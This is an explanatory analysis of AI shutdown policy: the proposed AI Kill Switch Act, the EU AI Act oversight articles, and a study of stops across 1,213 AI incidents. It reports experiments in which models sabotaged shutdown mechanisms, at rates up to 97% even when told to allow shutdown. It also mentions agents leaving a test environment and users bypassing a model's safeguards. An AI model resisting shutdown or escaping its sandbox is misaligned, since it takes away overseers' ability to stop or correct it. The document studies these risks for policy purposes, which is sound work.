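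Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill has not become law. At the end of November, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that there was no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or on two other AI bills.

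The sponsors present the bill as a response to the June withdrawal and the intrusion at Hugging Face. They write in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. But the bill may not cover either event. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion began in a test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", though, so OpenAI could still have argued that the exclusion applied.

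The bill fits the Fable 5 case no better. A user who persuades a model to bypass its safeguards has not obviously caused any of the four incidents. And the Secretary could act only after an incident, so the bill wouldn't support a preventive order like the one in June. The bill also covers a developer only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this revenue test would exempt a model in its first year on sale, when its faults are least known. The department could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

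### Perez's four questions

Perez's four questions about any stop provide a way to compare these regimes: what someone can technically stop and with what side effects, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in deciding. The last row of the table adds restarting, which Perez treats as part of the same design problem.

| Question | June directive | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI Kill Switch Act |
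|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | Foreign nationals' access to two models, in practice all access | A high-risk system, or one organisation's use of it | An account, a pattern of use or a whole system |
| Who has the authority? | The Commerce Department, acting through Anthropic | Human overseers and the deployer | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the developer |
| What evidence is enough? | A demonstrated bypass, with no published finding | For the deployer, reason to consider that there is a risk | A determination that a listed incident has occurred |
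| Whose knowledge counts? | The government's, over Anthropic's objections | Trained overseers' and the deployer's | The Secretary's, after consultation, with an appeal |
| When may it restart? | Worked out during the episode | No rule | No rule |

None of the three addresses one agent stopping another. The directive was an order to a company. Article 14 requires that "natural persons" be able to interrupt the system, so an AI auditor can't fill that role, but the article doesn't prevent a company from also giving the auditor the right to stop the system.

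The American bill comes closest, probably by accident, because it would make interference with a "lawful instruction to shut down" an incident without specifying who has to give the instruction. If an AI auditor's order qualified, the Department of Homeland Security could get involved when an agent run by a covered developer resisted its auditor. If only a person's order qualified, the same resistance might still count as subverting a monitoring mechanism, which the bill lists under loss of control. An agent that wrongly shut down its own overseer could also fall under loss of control.

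### What 1,213 incidents can show

Perez found from reports in the AI Incident Database that no stop occurred in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Two language models from different laboratories coded the reports independently, following a protocol Perez had fixed in advance.

Where Perez judged that a stop had been possible but absent, what was missing depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical means of intervening, but nobody had clear legal authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and agentic systems, the technical capacity was mostly missing. A new legal power could help with the first group, but it would do little for the second unless the law also required somebody to build the means to stop these systems.

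Stops were also more common when the system was more autonomous. Perez takes this as an early sign of the problem with agents. It may equally reflect who operates such systems, since a regulator can call the known owner of a fleet of self-driving cars but not the anonymous maker of a deepfake.

These findings are rough. The coders worked from reports written for other purposes, which may describe a harm without saying how it ended, so some of the cases without a stop may have had one. In other cases, the idea of a stop hardly applies. For example, switching off the model that made a deepfake doesn't take down the image once someone has published it. The coders also had to judge whether a stop that never happened had been possible, and that judgement is especially uncertain where someone would have had to build the technical means first.

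Using two models from rival laboratories guards against the quirks of either one, but less well against mistakes they share. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. Fixing the protocol in advance kept Perez from adjusting the categories to suit the results, but the categories could still be wrong. The contrast between kinds of harm is probably more reliable than the 80% figure, because a tendency to miss stops could produce that contrast only if it affected some kinds of case much more than others.

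Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. South Korea provides for emergency shutdown of information services, but only at a government agency's request. The count of seven depends on which forty instruments Perez chose, and one binding law in a large market can matter more than a dozen guidelines. The lack of rules for restarting is harder to attribute to that choice, since the American bill, which Perez treats separately because it has not been enacted, lacks them too.

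### Several places to stop, and a public emergency power

Perez argues that no single switch can control a system whose parts belong to different organisations, and that the law shouldn't rely on the agent's cooperation. The second point rests partly on experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, made most of them more likely to resist shutdown.

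Those trials were staged, and the models may have suspected it. Perez also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, in which resisting shutdown was among the rarest kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. Even that lower rate would be far too high if stopping an agent depended on its agreement.

The first part of Perez's proposal aims to make sure that somebody can stop a dangerous system:

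- **Several stopping sites.** The duty to maintain a means of stopping at every site would fall on several organisations. One might revoke the agent's credentials, another cut off its tools, and a third stop the computers it runs on.
- **A public emergency power.** The state could order a stop at the level of infrastructure, such as cloud computing, without waiting for the agent's owner to agree.
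- **Access to evidence.** Supervising authorities and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the information on which a stop must rest.

The second part assumes that stops will sometimes fail. It calls for redundant channels, ways to contain and repair harm already under way, and fallbacks that work without AI. Perez compares the two parts to climate policy, which involves both reducing emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

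The case for a public power is strongest when the developer doesn't know that its agents are causing harm, as OpenAI didn't in July, or when the harm falls on outsiders and the developer bears the cost of stopping. An order to an infrastructure provider could also stop an agent before anyone had identified its owner. The right to evidence might also have helped in June. If an independent evaluator had been able to test the bypass, the government and Anthropic would have had test results to argue about as well as a verbal report.

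### The case against a public stop right

A government can misuse an emergency power, and loose definitions make that easier. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator didn't intend could count as a loss-of-control scenario. The bill requires the order to be proportionate and gives serious examples, such as disobedience in critical infrastructure, but the examples don't limit the definition. Because software does unintended things every day, a hostile official could find a qualifying incident at almost any large developer. The order would stand while the company appealed to the Secretary who had issued it.

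The power to stop a system can also influence companies even when the government doesn't use it. Around the time of the June directive, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6, under protest, at the government's request, which rested only on voluntary agreements. A company that knows the government can switch off its main product has a reason to give way to requests on other matters, which no court reviews.

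The June episode supports both sides of this argument. The government stopped a product on undisclosed grounds, which is what opponents of such powers fear, but it did so without a law written for the purpose. An executive order signed a week earlier had stated that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models, and the government used export controls instead. The bill's defined triggers, report to Congress and judicial review would give a company more protection than Anthropic had, but only if the government used the new procedure. The bill does not restrict export controls, so an official who found that procedure inconvenient could still use them.

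Disruption is the most concrete objection. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, and cyber-defenders who used Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access along with any attackers who might have exploited the bypass. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about business continuity under the House bill. A stop at the infrastructure level could be more disruptive, because a cloud provider that can't isolate one customer's agents might have to shut down other customers' work too. That would repeat Anthropic's problem with nationality on a larger scale.

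Such an order also wouldn't reach every system. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that capable models might copy themselves elsewhere or disable the switch. People can copy models more easily than models can copy themselves. Once a developer has released a model for download, it can't withdraw the copies on other people's machines, so a right to order developers to stop their systems most affects those that kept control of their models.

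These objections are stronger against total stops than against narrow ones. Before a full shutdown, the House bill would have the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as slowing the service, disabling capabilities, or switching to a backup or an earlier version. It would also let the Secretary suspend a single pattern of use. Such an order in June could have blocked the demonstrated bypass and left everyone else's agents running. But Anthropic restored access only after it had trained a classifier to recognise that bypass, so it may not have been able to block the bypass alone on 12 June.
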